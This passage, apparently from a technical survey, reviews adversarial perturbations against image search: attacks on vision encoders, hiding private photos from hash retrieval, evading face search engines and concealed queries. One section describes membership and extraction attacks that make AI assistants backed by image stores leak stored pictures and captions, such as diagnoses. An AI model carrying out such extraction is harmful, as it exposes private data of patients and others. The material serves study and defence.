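All these results date from 2018 and 2019 and concern convolutional networks. In white-box tests from 2025 and 2026, newer encoders did no better, even though the changes to the images were much smaller.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked four sizes of DINOv2, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They lowered the cosine similarity between the original and altered descriptors, as PIRE in effect does, but first subtracted the average descriptor of training pictures. This corrects for the fact that some encoders place all their descriptors on one side of the origin, which gives even unrelated pictures a high cosine similarity. They kept the average error to about 2.5 brightness levels. Before testing, they saved each picture as a PNG and reloaded it, so the changes had survived rounding.

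On the easy queries of Revisited Oxford, a corrected version of Oxford5k, the smallest model's mAP fell from 82.1 to 0.6. The largest model, some fifty times bigger, did slightly better, falling from 85.2 to 7.4, but that is still too low for a usable search engine. Among the three smaller models, robustness did not increase with size. The collapse that Belousov and colleagues found in the smallest model also occurred in the next two sizes, whose mAP fell below 1.6.

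Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence on a vision-language encoder in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They used PIRE's objective, maximising the distance between normalised descriptors, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 100 iterations. On the revised Oxford and Paris collections, mAP fell close to zero for CLIP and for DreamSim, which combines three encoders and learns from human judgements of similarity. A CLIP model they had fine-tuned on altered images was much more robust. The evidence for SigLIP still comes from captioning, not search. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the SigLIP encoder inside PaliGemma, a standard caption-quality score fell from 131.4 to 16.4.

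White-box attacks can also work against some systems whose exact model is private. Pulfer and colleagues used the public DINOv2 model to compute changes to images, then tested those images on fine-tuned versions of the model in a classification task. Accuracy under attack was 10.4% when fine-tuning had only added small adapter matrices to the network (LoRA), and 92.4% when it had retrained the whole network. A company that lightly adapts a public encoder should therefore include white-box attacks in its tests.

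Editing still weakens the standard gradient attack, as it did in 2019, but attackers can now prepare for it. Belousov and colleagues compared this attack with the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA). In each round, SIA makes several copies of the picture, randomly alters blocks of each copy by resizing, flipping, rotating or adding noise, and averages the gradients. The resulting change has to work under many distortions. The table gives the mAP of the smallest DINOv2 on the easy Oxford queries when the system processes each query before searching.

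| Processing before the search | Unaltered | Standard attack | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mirror the picture | 85.49 | 82.02 | 4.02 |
| JPEG compression | 84.62 | 82.72 | 12.8 |
| Blur | 82.08 | 81.63 | 75.0 |

With JPEG compression, the search still loses most of its accuracy to SIA, but a tester who ran only the standard attack would conclude that it was safe. The recovery that Liu and colleagues saw after halving the size of their pictures has the same limitation, because they had not designed PIRE to survive resizing. Blurring held up far better than compression and lowered the score on unaltered queries by only 2.4 points.

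## Keeping private images out of search results

Once a photograph is indexed, strangers can search for it with pictures its owner has never seen. The owner can keep it out of their results only by altering it before upload so that none of those pictures retrieves it. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues developed a way to do this for systems that use hash codes, and described it as "stashing" the image in the hash space.

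### A platform that sells searches

Xiao and colleagues imagine a social network or search engine that collects its users' photographs and sells search access to advertisers and data brokers, who pay per query and can run as many as they can afford. Suppose a woman has turned off location access on her phone but uploads a photograph of her street. An advertiser could search with a matching picture, work out where she is, and send her promotions for nearby shops. Although she has no control over the platform's policy, she can alter the photograph before uploading it.

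The broker searches with probe images, a set of pictures that resembles the platform's collection. A broker who knows the private image shows a bicycle needs only bicycle probes. One who doesn't know what it shows, or who suspects that users have altered their pictures, can try probes from every category.

### The cost of a search

Suppose the broker has N probes, and n of them lie within the retrieval threshold of the private image. A probe picked at random finds the image with probability n/N, so the broker needs N/n queries on average. With 10,000 probes of which 100 lie close enough, about 100 queries suffice. With only one close enough, the average is about 10,000. (A broker who never repeats a probe would need about 5,000, because the one useful probe is equally likely to be anywhere on the list.)

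Whether a higher cost protects anyone depends on the price and the searcher's motive. If a query cost one cent, reducing n from 100 to 1 would raise the cost of finding the image from $1 to $100. A stalker might pay $100 to find it, but an advertiser would not pay that much to show one person an advertisement.

The formula also suits a broker who wants every private image less well than one who wants a particular image. For $100, the first broker can run all 10,000 probes once and retrieve every private image that has at least one probe nearby, even if there are thousands, so an image is safe from this broker only if n is zero.

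### Why distance from the original is not enough

The obvious method, also used to make queries fail, is to alter the photograph until its hash code is as far as possible from the original code. This works against a broker who searches only with pictures from the photograph's own category. Xiao and colleagues found that it often fails against a broker who tries all categories, because the altered image may appear in the results for a different category.

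This happens because moving an image's hash code away from the original can bring it closer to the codes of unrelated images. A perfect attack flips every bit, which gives the code farthest from the original. If another image's code differs from the original in d of its m bits, it differs from the flipped code in the other m − d. Suppose the codes have 48 bits, and a photograph of a bicycle is 14 bits from photographs of motorbikes and 36 bits from photographs of teapots. After a perfect attack, it is 34 bits from the motorbikes and 12 bits from the teapots. With a retrieval threshold of 15 bits, a search with a picture of a teapot returns the bicycle. Most other categories may still be too far away, but the broker can find the photograph by searching with a picture from the nearest one.

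Real attacks flip most of the bits but not all of them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the average distance from the original levelled off at about 40 of 48 bits after 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles, it levelled off at about 35. At most of the distances Xiao and colleagues tested, a broker who tried every category still found the image within 100 queries. The CIFAR-10 images were easier to find than the digits because pictures within one CIFAR-10 category vary more, so their codes spread out and leave fewer gaps in which to hide an image.

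### Moving away from every group of images

The remedy is to aim for one of those gaps. The method has five steps:

1. The user collects pictures that resemble the platform's collection and computes their hash codes.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the codes into groups of similar codes. Varied categories can form several groups, so there are more groups than categories: 15 to 30 for a collection with ten categories, and 150 to 300 for one with a hundred.
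3. For each group i, the user counts how many images lie at each distance from the group's centre cᵢ and fits a quadratic curve Fᵢ to the counts.
4. The altered image x′ receives the score L(x′) = Σᵢ Fᵢ(D(x′, cᵢ))², where D is the Hamming distance. The score is high when x′ lies at a distance from some centre where many of that group's images also lie.
5. The usual gradient loop lowers the score within the perturbation budget.

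The counts matter because a crowded group exposes an image to more probes than a sparse one. A quadratic fits the counts only roughly. An S-shaped curve fits them almost perfectly, but it is nearly flat at distances where there are few images, so the gradient vanishes there and the loop stalls.

The quadratic has its minimum at a specific distance from the centre. If that distance is greater than the group's radius plus the retrieval threshold, and the altered image reaches it, no member of the group can retrieve the image. For example, if the radius is 10 bits and the threshold is 8, an image 20 bits from the centre is at least 10 bits from every member. But this guarantee covers only one group at a time, and moving the image away from one group can bring it closer to another. It also covers only the pictures in the user's own sample, and the broker searches with different ones.

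### How much harder the search becomes

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), 100 categories of ImageNet, and a tenth of the categories of Places365, a collection of scenes included to imitate location searches. They treated 500 pictures in each collection as private. Without protection, a broker who tried every category needed at most about 10 queries to find a private image in CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, and at most about 100 in ImageNet or Places365.

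The table shows the results after stashing, with strict retrieval thresholds of 6 to 8 bits. The last column gives the average n, which is the number of probes divided by the expected number of queries.

| Collection | Probes | Expected queries | Average number of probes that find a private image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1.1 million | 0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 58 million | 0.001 |
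| ImageNet | 100,000 | 770,000 | 0.13 |
| Places365 | 36,000 | 20,000 | 1.8 |

Xiao and colleagues report a gain of 2 to 7 orders of magnitude over no protection, and of 1 to 3 over the simple method of maximising distance. The gain of seven orders comes from the pictures of clothing. The gain is only about two orders on Places365, the collection closest to the case of the woman and her street. On average, nearly two probes still find each private image in that collection.

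The figure of 58 million queries is far more than a broker with 60,000 probes would make. It means that almost none of the 500 private images had any probe close enough, so even running all the probes would find almost nothing. That is a strong result, but an average can hide individuals who remain exposed. If 499 images had no close probe and the last one had 500 close probes, the average n would be 1 and the formula would give 60,000 queries, yet a broker would find the exposed image after about 120. Anyone claiming that a method protects privacy should therefore also report the share of images that no probe finds.

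The result also depends on the threshold the platform chooses. At looser thresholds of 10 to 16 bits, which balance missed matches against false ones, the expected number of queries was about 10,000 or fewer on every collection. Against a broker who already knows the category, stashing was no better than the simple method and sometimes slightly worse, because it does not push the image as far from the original.

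The changes are fairly hard to see, with structural similarity to the original averaging between 0.89 and 0.98. Altering a picture took about four seconds on a consumer graphics card.

### Other ways to find the picture

Ordinary classifiers still recognise most stashed pictures. Stashing lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 90.8% to 81.7% on ImageNet, and from 85.3% to 73.1% on Places365. Xiao and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the platform's photo-sorting tools keep working. But it also weakens privacy, because a platform that labels its pictures with a classifier can sell searches for the word "bicycle", and a stashed photograph of a bicycle will probably come up.

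A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. *PROVE* (2026) describes a system that uses several vision models to reconstruct a text prompt from a picture. An alteration computed against one of these models, CLIP, made the prompt less specific but did not affect the other models.

Searching with the stashed picture itself also returns it, because the distance between the query and the stored image is zero. Most strangers will have this copy, since the owner publishes only the altered version. Stashing can therefore hide a photograph only from people who search with the unaltered original or a similar picture.

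The platform can also look for stashed pictures directly, because few other pictures lie near them. Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023), in *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*, measure the average distance from a picture to its nearest results and combine this with two other checks. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined checks missed 7.5% of the images altered by the simple method on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Xiao, Wang and Gao did not test stashed images, but stashing is designed to put images in empty regions, so the distance check should work on them too.

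### What the user has to know

The main results assume a white-box setting. The user needs the platform's exact network, including its hashing layer, and a sample that resembles the platform's collection. The user also needs the retrieval threshold to know whether a gap is wide enough. The code that Xiao released cannot alter a picture without files containing the trained model and the collection's hash codes. Researchers can download these files for the test collections, but a commercial platform has no reason to offer its own.

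Without access to the retrieval model, the user has to rely on transfer from a surrogate model. Xiao and colleagues tested such transfer with three pairs of networks for each collection. They counted a picture as protected if fewer than 100 probes retrieved it. By the N/n formula, a picture that just meets this standard takes only a few hundred queries to find.

| Collection | Stashed pictures that pass | Unaltered pictures that pass | Queries needed at the limit |
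|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22–44% | 10% | 500 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 52–60% | 6% | 600 |
| ImageNet | 22–36% | 13% | 1,000 |
| Places365 | 31–45% | 12% | 360 |

The paper's summary gives the transfer rate as 30 to 60%, but the weakest pairs fall below that range. Stashing hides some pictures even when the user guesses the wrong network. But on every collection except Fashion-MNIST, most pictures remained easy to find, and a user who cannot see the platform's model cannot tell whether their own are among them. A later section covers transfer in general.

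The alteration also has to survive compression, since many websites compress uploaded pictures. Xiao and colleagues did not report testing this. For comparison, *PrivMark* (2026), which alters photographs so that vision-language models reveal less about them, lost about half of its effect when the altered picture was saved as a JPEG at quality 50.

Later methods address some of these problems. In *Proactive Privacy-preserving Learning for Retrieval*, Zhang, Huang and Xu (2021) train a network to alter images while a surrogate search model learns to keep finding them. This should favour changes that still work after the platform adapts somewhat. *Proactive Privacy-preserving Learning for Cross-modal Retrieval* (2023) extends the idea to searches across different kinds of data, such as finding pictures from text.

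*A Fast Method for Protecting Users' Privacy in Image Hash Retrieval System* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a targeted attack that moves the private image towards another category. With 48-bit codes on Flickr photographs, the altered images retrieved pictures of the target category with a mean average precision of 85% to 89%, compared with 81% for unaltered images retrieving their own category. Because of query symmetry, searches for the target category should return the private image. The method therefore hides a picture from a broker who searches only its true category, but not from one who searches every category.

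### Private image stores behind AI assistants

Some AI assistants search private image collections. A hospital, for example, might connect a vision-language model to a store of scans with notes attached. When someone submits a picture, the system retrieves the most similar ones from the store and passes them to the model, which uses them in its answer. The answers can reveal what the store contains, even if the person asking has no direct access to it.

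In a membership test, an attacker who has a picture tries to find out whether it is in the store. *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?* tested this on three vision-language models and four collections, one of them of medical images. The attacker submitted a picture and asked whether it matched any of the retrieved ones. The attack's F1 scores were between 0.89 and 0.99 out of 1. F1 combines the share of stored pictures the attacker recognises with the share of "yes" answers that are correct. In a second attack, the models repeated a stored picture's exact caption, which in a hospital could be a diagnosis. This happened for 38% to 84% of the stored pictures, depending on the model and collection.

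The attacker does not always need to submit the picture. In *ImageAuditor*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used only text queries, which they optimised to retrieve the picture. They present the method as a way for artists and other copyright holders to check whether a system has taken their work. With four queries per picture, a stored picture scored higher than one outside the store in 82% to 91% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Without access to the system's encoder, the figure was about 75%.

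An attacker can extract stored pictures without having a copy of any of them. In *Walking the Embedding Space*, Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker knows only that the assistant answers with images and what kind of assistant it is, such as one for radiology. They combined their own pictures with ones they had already recovered so that each query could reach a new part of the store. A run of 2,500 queries reached about 1% of a store of 79,793 radiology images, 9% to 10% of 10,537 document scans and about 5% of 14,154 web images.

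The assistants then reproduced many of the pictures that the search had retrieved, up to 611 different radiology images in one run. This count is an upper bound because the similarity measure also matched 5% to 13% of unrelated pairs. Jica and colleagues attacked systems they had built themselves, without the safeguards a commercial service might have, and ran each configuration once. They propose several countermeasures for operators, such as blocking answers that closely copy a stored picture, but tested none of them. The people in the pictures can't apply any of these measures themselves.

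### Would altering the picture first help?

Ordinary edits give stored pictures only a little protection. In *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, Al-Lawati and Wang repeated the membership test after cropping, blurring, rotating or otherwise editing the stored copies, while the attacker still submitted the originals. The average F1 score ranged from 0.96 to 0.60, with rotation giving the most protection. Even at 0.60, the attacker would still recognise about 43% of the stored pictures if false alarms stayed as rare as they were with unedited pictures. Covering part of a picture is also unlikely to hide it. *MrM* (2025), an earlier membership test, masks an object in the picture before submitting it and relies on the rest to retrieve the stored copy.

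A computed change could do much better, because it attacks the retrieval step. The assistant can't reveal a picture that the retriever never passes to it, and small perturbations make image search with an undefended CLIP fail almost completely. The white-box assumption is also more realistic here than on a commercial search platform. According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues, most systems that pair an assistant with a retriever use a publicly available version of CLIP, so the owner of a picture could often compute the change on the right encoder. A membership test would then probably fail with the original picture, but it would still succeed with the altered copy.

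It is harder to predict how well stashing would protect against extraction. Most of these systems return the nearest pictures however far away they are, so distance alone doesn't keep a stashed picture out of the results. This hardly matters for an ordinary query, because many ordinary pictures are closer. But Jica and colleagues blend pictures to reach the spaces between known ones, and a stashed picture sits in such a space. It could therefore be the nearest result for a blended query, though none of the studies above tested this.

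Often the person in the picture has no chance to alter it. A patient, for example, does not upload their own scan, and the hospital wants its assistant to find it. Protection then depends on the operator, who has some simple options. Al-Lawati and Wang found that placing the user's picture before the retrieved ones in the model's input, instead of after them, made the membership test much less successful.

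An artist who posts work online controls the upload, but may later want to check whether an AI company has taken the work. If the artist successfully altered the picture to keep it out of search results, searching with the original will find nothing even when the company has the altered copy. The artist should keep the altered file and search with that instead.

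## Hiding faces from face search engines

A face search engine lets someone who has only a photograph of a stranger find out who the stranger is. It is an image retrieval system whose index holds pictures of faces, each stored with a link to its source. Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020), in *FoggySight*, describe how such a service works:

1. The company scrapes public photographs from social networks and records the account behind each one.
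2. A neural network computes a descriptor for every face, typically 128 or 512 numbers. Its training places photographs of the same person close together and those of different people far apart.
3. A customer photographs a stranger in the street and uploads the picture.
4. The service returns the nearest faces in the index, with links to their profiles.

One named photograph in the index can be enough to identify a stranger, even if the network was not trained on that person's face. Evtimov and colleagues cite a 2018 report by the US standards agency NIST, which concluded that models could pick the right person out of 12 million with an error rate below 0.2%.

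People can't control which pictures strangers take of them, so to hide from a face search engine, they need their indexed photographs to be unfindable even when the query is an unaltered photograph of them. Some of the methods below solve an easier problem, in which the searcher has only a copy of the altered photograph to search with.

### Clearview AI and the courts

Clearview AI, the most prominent face search company, has collected more than 3 billion pictures from social networks, according to *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). US Immigration and Customs Enforcement is one of its paying customers, as Tim Cushing reported on the blog Techdirt in July 2026.

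Courts have not settled whether Clearview's business is legal. In Britain, the company is fighting a £7.5 million fine from the data protection regulator. The Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for October 19–21, 2026, on how far British law reaches companies based abroad (Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour, and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). In July 2026, a US federal appeals court threw out a settlement between Clearview and people who say it misused their public photographs (Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*). The court called the settlement's benefits "meager" and said someone representing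 the nationwide group should have agreed to the deal first (Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*).

### Why acting alone fails

The simplest protection is to alter each portrait before posting it, so that its descriptor moves away from those of the person's other photographs. *Protego* (2025) makes this practical for many pictures. It learns a pattern for one person's face from a small set of portraits, then fits the pattern to the pose and expression in each new photograph.

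Evtimov and colleagues tested the basic idea with a perturbation budget of 0.04 standard deviations of the picture's pixel values. In a picture with a standard deviation of 60 brightness levels, that is a change of 2.4 levels. When a person had altered all their indexed photographs, only about 10% of searches returned any of them in the first 100 results. When the person could alter only 75% of the photographs, the share of searches that found them rose steeply, because the unaltered ones still matched.

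Few people control every picture of themselves. The company may have scraped some pictures years ago, and friends also post unaltered ones, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Facial Image Privacy Preservation in Cloud-Based Services*. Even someone who could alter every picture would need the alteration to work almost every time. If each of 50 photographs independently had a 95% chance of staying out of the results, the chance that all 50 stayed out would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

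### Decoys from other people

FoggySight leaves a person's old photographs in the index and tries to push them down the search results. Volunteers, called protectors, alter their own portraits so that the network places them near the protected person's face, then post them publicly. These planted decoys still look like the protectors and link to the protectors' accounts, but a search for the protected person returns the decoys ahead of that person's own photographs.

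How well the protectors hide a person depends on where they aim. Evtimov and colleagues compared several choices using 19 people from VGGFace2, a standard collection of face photographs, with 50 unaltered pictures of each. When all protectors aimed at the same photograph of the protected person, that person still came first in 80% to 90% of searches. A new picture of the person may land far from the chosen photograph and close to another unaltered one. When each protector aimed at a randomly chosen photograph, the person came first in only about 20% of searches.

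Aiming at the average of the person's descriptors was 10 to 20 percentage points less effective at the top of the list, but it needed fewer decoys and worked better on long lists of results. With random targets, every list of 100 results still contained at least one photograph of the protected person, although most of the rest showed other people.

The number of decoys needed depends on whether the protectors have access to the search model. With full access, Evtimov and colleagues recommend two to four decoys for each unaltered photograph, but elsewhere they say that at least five are necessary to keep the person out of first place in more than half of searches. Without access, the protectors have to rely on transfer, meaning that decoys computed on one model also work on another. The researchers tested this by computing decoys on one network, while randomly cropping, brightening and adding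 noise to the pictures, and then trying them on a network trained on different faces. With enough decoys, the protected person came first in under 40% of searches, compared with 90% without decoys.

Evtimov and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Azure Face service, whose model is private. The service identified the protected person less than 10% of the time, but this required 36 decoys for every unaltered photograph and a limit on changes of 0.5. If that limit uses the same unit as before, it allows changes of up to 30 brightness levels in the example picture. They consider the damage to the pictures minor but did not ask users.

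At that ratio, a person with 50 scraped photographs needs 1,800 decoys. If all participants protect one another, each must on average post 36 altered portraits for every unaltered one already in the index. A social network could do this by altering its users' uploads automatically, but it could not protect them on other sites. Volunteers could use an app instead, though some might run old versions or choose the wrong targets.

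Protectors also take a risk. If one protector supplies most of the decoys for a protected person, a search will point to that protector, who may then face whatever the searcher intended for the protected person. In a police search, the protector could become a suspect. Evtimov and colleagues therefore want many protectors to share the work evenly. Sharing descriptors so that protectors know where to aim is also risky, because earlier research reconstructed faces from descriptors.

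### One perturbation for every portrait

Researchers at Wuhan University have worked on the easier problem, in which the searcher uses the altered photograph as the query. In their example, someone copies a portrait from LinkedIn and uses it to search for everyday pictures of the same person. The index contains only unaltered photographs, so the alteration has to work by making the query fail. It does not protect against a searcher who takes a new picture of the person.

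Tang, Ye and colleagues, in *Once and for All*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, compute a single perturbation that anyone can add to any portrait. It targets systems that use hash codes. Their method, UTAP, has three main steps:

1. For each person in the index, collect some photographs and compute their hash codes. Take a majority vote on each bit to get that person's centre. For example, the codes (+1, +1, −1), (+1, −1, −1) and (+1, +1, +1) give the centre (+1, +1, −1).
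2. Take another vote across all the people to get an overall centre.
3. Adjust the perturbation until it moves the codes of altered portraits as far as possible from the overall centre.

The third step makes little progress on some portraits, so the method also moves them away from the centres of randomly chosen groups of people. Tang and colleagues chose the overall centre because networks with different designs produced similar clusters of codes and almost the same overall centre. A perturbation that moves portraits away from that centre on one network should therefore do the same on others.

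The tests covered 28 people from CASIA-WebFace, with an index of 12,370 photographs, and 28 from VGGFace2, with an index of 11,413. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the common choice for attacks on classifiers. The table gives the range of mAP across four networks with 64-bit codes, counting only the first 300 results.

| Collection | Unaltered queries | Altered, same network | Altered, other networks |
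|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 86–91 | 5–6 | 17–58 |
| VGGFace2 | 93–96 | 5–8 | 21–62 |

With 28 people, results in random order would score about 4%, so the search is nearly useless when the attacker has the right network. On other networks, the damage ranges from severe to small enough that much of the search still works.

### Training the perturbation to survive compression

Social networks compress and resize uploads, which can remove a perturbation. *Three-in-One* (Lv, Tang and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains its perturbation against a simulator of this processing. The simulator alters small overlapping tiles of the picture, then the whole picture, and includes a version of JPEG compression that gradients can pass through. Training alternates between adjusting the perturbation to survive the simulator and adjusting the simulator to remove it. The method also replaces the overall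 centre with the centres of individual people and of random groups.

They then uploaded 84 altered portraits to each of three social networks, downloaded them and used them as queries on the CASIA-WebFace collection. The table gives the average mAP on three neural networks other than the one used to compute the perturbation.

| Platform | Unaltered | UTAP | Three-in-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 84.7 | 38.5 | 27.6 |
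| WeChat | 83.7 | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| Weibo | 85.2 | 22.8 | 21.6 |

Training against compression helped most on Facebook and hardly at all on Weibo, and it did not help in every simulated test. In the worst case, on VGGFace2, JPEG compression at quality 60 left an mAP of 60.1 with Three-in-One and 54.1 with UTAP. Lv and colleagues also show an altered portrait that returned no results on Google Images after passing through Facebook, but one example does not give a success rate.

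Both methods assume that the user knows whose pictures are in the index and has some photographs of each person. That is feasible with 28 people but not with a company's index of billions of pictures. It is also hard to tell from the mAP scores how much privacy the methods provide. A searcher needs only one correct photograph with a name attached to identify someone, so the share of searches that return at least one would be more informative.

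Neither study put altered portraits in the index and searched for them with unaltered ones. Query symmetry suggests that altering the indexed portraits might work in a system with a fixed threshold. But Tang and colleagues found that most altered portraits cluster around a new centre, whoever they show. An operator who noticed this cluster could identify the altered portraits.

### Do protective perturbations survive in practice?

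Wang and colleagues argue that perturbations give people a false sense of privacy. They offer four reasons:

- Companies update their models, which can fix the weakness that a perturbation exploits.
- No perturbation works on every model.
- Compression and other processing weaken it.
- The usual method fixes a limit on visible damage and then seeks as much privacy as that limit allows, which may be too little.

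One test used 100 portraits on which the protection had worked well, either saved as JPEGs at quality 90 or with random noise added. Both changes weakened Fawkes, a free protection tool, and OPOM, which computes one perturbation per person. AMT-GAN, which adds synthetic make-up, withstood compression but was slightly weakened by noise.

In another test, Wang and colleagues compared each protected portrait with its original. The table gives the share of VGGFace2 portraits that each recogniser failed to match with the original. Amazon and Face++ are commercial services, and the others are research models. The last column shows PerceptFace, their own method.

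| Recogniser | Fawkes | AMT-GAN | PerceptFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 58.2% | 26.2% | 93.7% |
| IR152 | 8.0% | 3.4% | 98.9% |
| MobileFace | 0.3% | 1.0% | 92.6% |
| Amazon | 19% | 25% | 100% |
| Face++ | 2% | 5% | 99% |

This test is harsher than a real search, because a searcher would normally have a different photograph of the person, and two photographs differ even without protection. The low figures for Fawkes and AMT-GAN therefore understate how often the tools would work. Wang and colleagues blame the poor results on updates to the commercial services, since the tools had done better in their original tests. But the team could not run older versions of the services for comparison, so the tools may simply transfer badly to them.

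In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested whether perturbations meant to stop AI tools from editing a portrait or turning it into a talking video survive two ordinary changes in a row. They compressed 100 protected portraits as JPEGs at quality 75, shrank them to half size and gave them to the tools. They then measured the structural similarity (SSIM) between the output and what the tools produce from an unprotected portrait. An SSIM of 1 would mean that the protection had no effect.

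DF-RAP, a method designed to survive social networks' compression, had held up fairly well against compression alone, but its SSIM rose from 0.51 to 0.88. Other methods started with less effect or lost less of it. FaceLock's SSIM, for instance, rose from 0.52 to 0.60.

These results do not measure face search, which may be affected differently. They still matter for Three-in-One, because Lv and colleagues started from DF-RAP's trained simulator. Their uploads to real platforms are good evidence that the perturbation survives being posted to a social network once, but it might not survive if someone then takes a screenshot, shrinks it and posts it elsewhere.

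### Replacing the face

PerceptFace replaces the face instead of adding a perturbation. One network extracts the features that identify the person, and another extracts the rest, such as expression, lighting and hair. A small third network changes the identifying features, and a generator draws a new face from the result. Training penalises visible changes, especially where people notice them most, such as the eyes and mouth. The aim is a face that friends recognise at a glance but a face recognition system identifies as someone else.

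This should withstand compression better, because the posted picture shows slightly different facial features. Wang and colleagues passed 20 photographs through five social networks, including Facebook and Instagram, and neither Amazon nor Face++ matched any of them to the originals.

They also asked 30 people to pick out all the pictures of a celebrity from nine photographs, one of which showed the celebrity with an altered face. In 91% of 564 answers, participants included the altered picture. But celebrities are easy to recognise, and most of the photographs also showed the upper body. Wang and colleagues say the method suits pictures of people doing something, where friends can also recognise them by their clothes and surroundings.

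The test compared the similarity of pairs of pictures with a fixed threshold and did not search an index. On Amazon's scale from 0 to 1, altered faces still had an average similarity of 0.39 to the originals, while a more drastic replacement method, Disguise, reduced it to 0.09. A search engine that lists the nearest faces regardless of distance might still rank the right person highly. PerceptFace also changes only new uploads, so old photographs remain just as useful to a searcher.

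### A fixed photograph and a changing model

Radiya-Dixit and Hong (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, identify a problem that better perturbations cannot remove. Users alter a photograph once, before posting it, and can't change the copy that a company scrapes. The alteration then has to fool every model the company adopts, including models not yet invented, because the company can keep the file, install a new network and recompute all its descriptors.

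Radiya-Dixit and Hong tested Fawkes, which people had downloaded more than 500,000 times, and a similar tool called LowKey. Both try to spoil the training of a face recognition model. A company could defeat them by waiting for better models, even if it knew nothing about the tools. If it could run the tools itself, it could also train a model to resist them and detect altered uploads (a later section covers these defences). The same argument applies to a search index.

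Even if an altered photograph is likely to stay hidden after one change of model, its chance of staying hidden through every change falls over time. If that chance were 90% for each change, and the changes were independent, the photograph would have a 35% chance of staying hidden through ten of them. A single match is enough for the company, because it can then record the name.

FoggySight is also vulnerable to a change of model. If a new model recognises the decoys as the protectors, it groups them with the protectors' other photographs in the index, and the protected person's old photographs return to the top of the results. Protectors can post new decoys made for the new model, which someone hiding a single photograph can't do, but they first have to learn that the model has changed.

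Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, are more optimistic about protective perturbations in general. They argue that the underlying weakness has survived a decade of new network designs and will probably persist. Wang and colleagues expect companies to fix it, but the two claims are compatible. New models may remain vulnerable to perturbations computed for them even if they are not fooled by the perturbation in an old photograph, which was computed for an old model. Zhang and colleagues also find that most protections have faced only opponents who do not adapt, or adapt weakly.

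An altered portrait may still help someone who wants to make casual searches less reliable for a while. Evtimov and colleagues say that their scheme is not enough for people who must not be found. They advise those people to keep their photographs out of the index, or to make pictures of themselves useless as queries, for example by blurring them. Deleting photographs that a company already holds is more dependable than altering them in any way, because a new model cannot find a deleted picture.

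## Building a query that conceals the image being searched for

A concealed query protects the searcher from the company that runs the search engine by sending it a harmless-looking picture in place of the private one. This differs from the methods for portraits and private photographs, which protect people from a searcher.

Tolias and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 as the targeted mismatch attack. In their example, an altered picture of a flower retrieves photographs of a tower. They knew of no earlier targeted attack on image retrieval. The closest precedent they cite is from speech recognition, where other researchers had made sounds that triggered commands on devices but that people could not recognise as speech.

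### What the attack minimises

The flower is the carrier image c, the tower is the target image t, and x is the altered flower. The attack crops the flower to the tower's shape, so that all three have the same size. It then changes x to make the following score as small as possible:

L(x) = M(x, t) + λ · D(x, c)

M is the mismatch between what the network computes for x and what it computes for t. D is the distortion, the average squared difference between the colour values of x and those of the original flower, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight λ sets how much distortion counts relative to mismatch.

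Suppose the mismatch M is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two descriptors. One candidate matches the tower with a mismatch of 0 and a distortion of 0.02. Another has a mismatch of 0.05 and a distortion of 0.005. With λ = 1, they score 0.02 and 0.055, so the first is better because its score is lower. Raising λ to 10 changes the scores to 0.2 and 0.1, which makes the less distorted picture better.

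The user wants a picture that does not look like the tower, but the formula gives a better score to one that looks like the flower. Tolias and colleagues made this substitution because it is hard to write a formula for whether two pictures look different to a person.

A concealed query can be much more visibly distorted than an altered portrait that its owner still wants to post, because even a grainy picture of a flower hides the tower being searched for. The attack therefore has no fixed perturbation budget, and in most of the experiments λ was 0, so the optimization did not penalize distortion.

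With λ = 0, the photograph of the tower itself is a perfect but useless solution to the formula. In practice, the computation starts from the flower and settles on a good match that is much closer to the flower than to the tower. This is plausible because the attack can adjust about 2.4 million colour values in a picture of 1024 × 768 pixels, while the descriptor from ResNet18, one of the networks tested, has only 512 numbers.

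The attack runs the usual gradient loop with the Adam optimiser, normally for 100 rounds, and clips the colour values to the valid range after each round. If the score does not settle, the attack starts again with one-fifth of the step size and twice as many rounds.

### Three ways to match the target

The attack needs full access to the network that turns a picture into a grid of pattern strengths. The user may know less about the steps after that, so Tolias and colleagues define three versions of M.

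If the user knows how the system pools the grid into a descriptor, the attack can compare the descriptors directly:

M = 1 − f(x) · f(t),

where f(x) is the descriptor of x. When M reaches 0, the two pictures have the same descriptor and return the same results in the same order.

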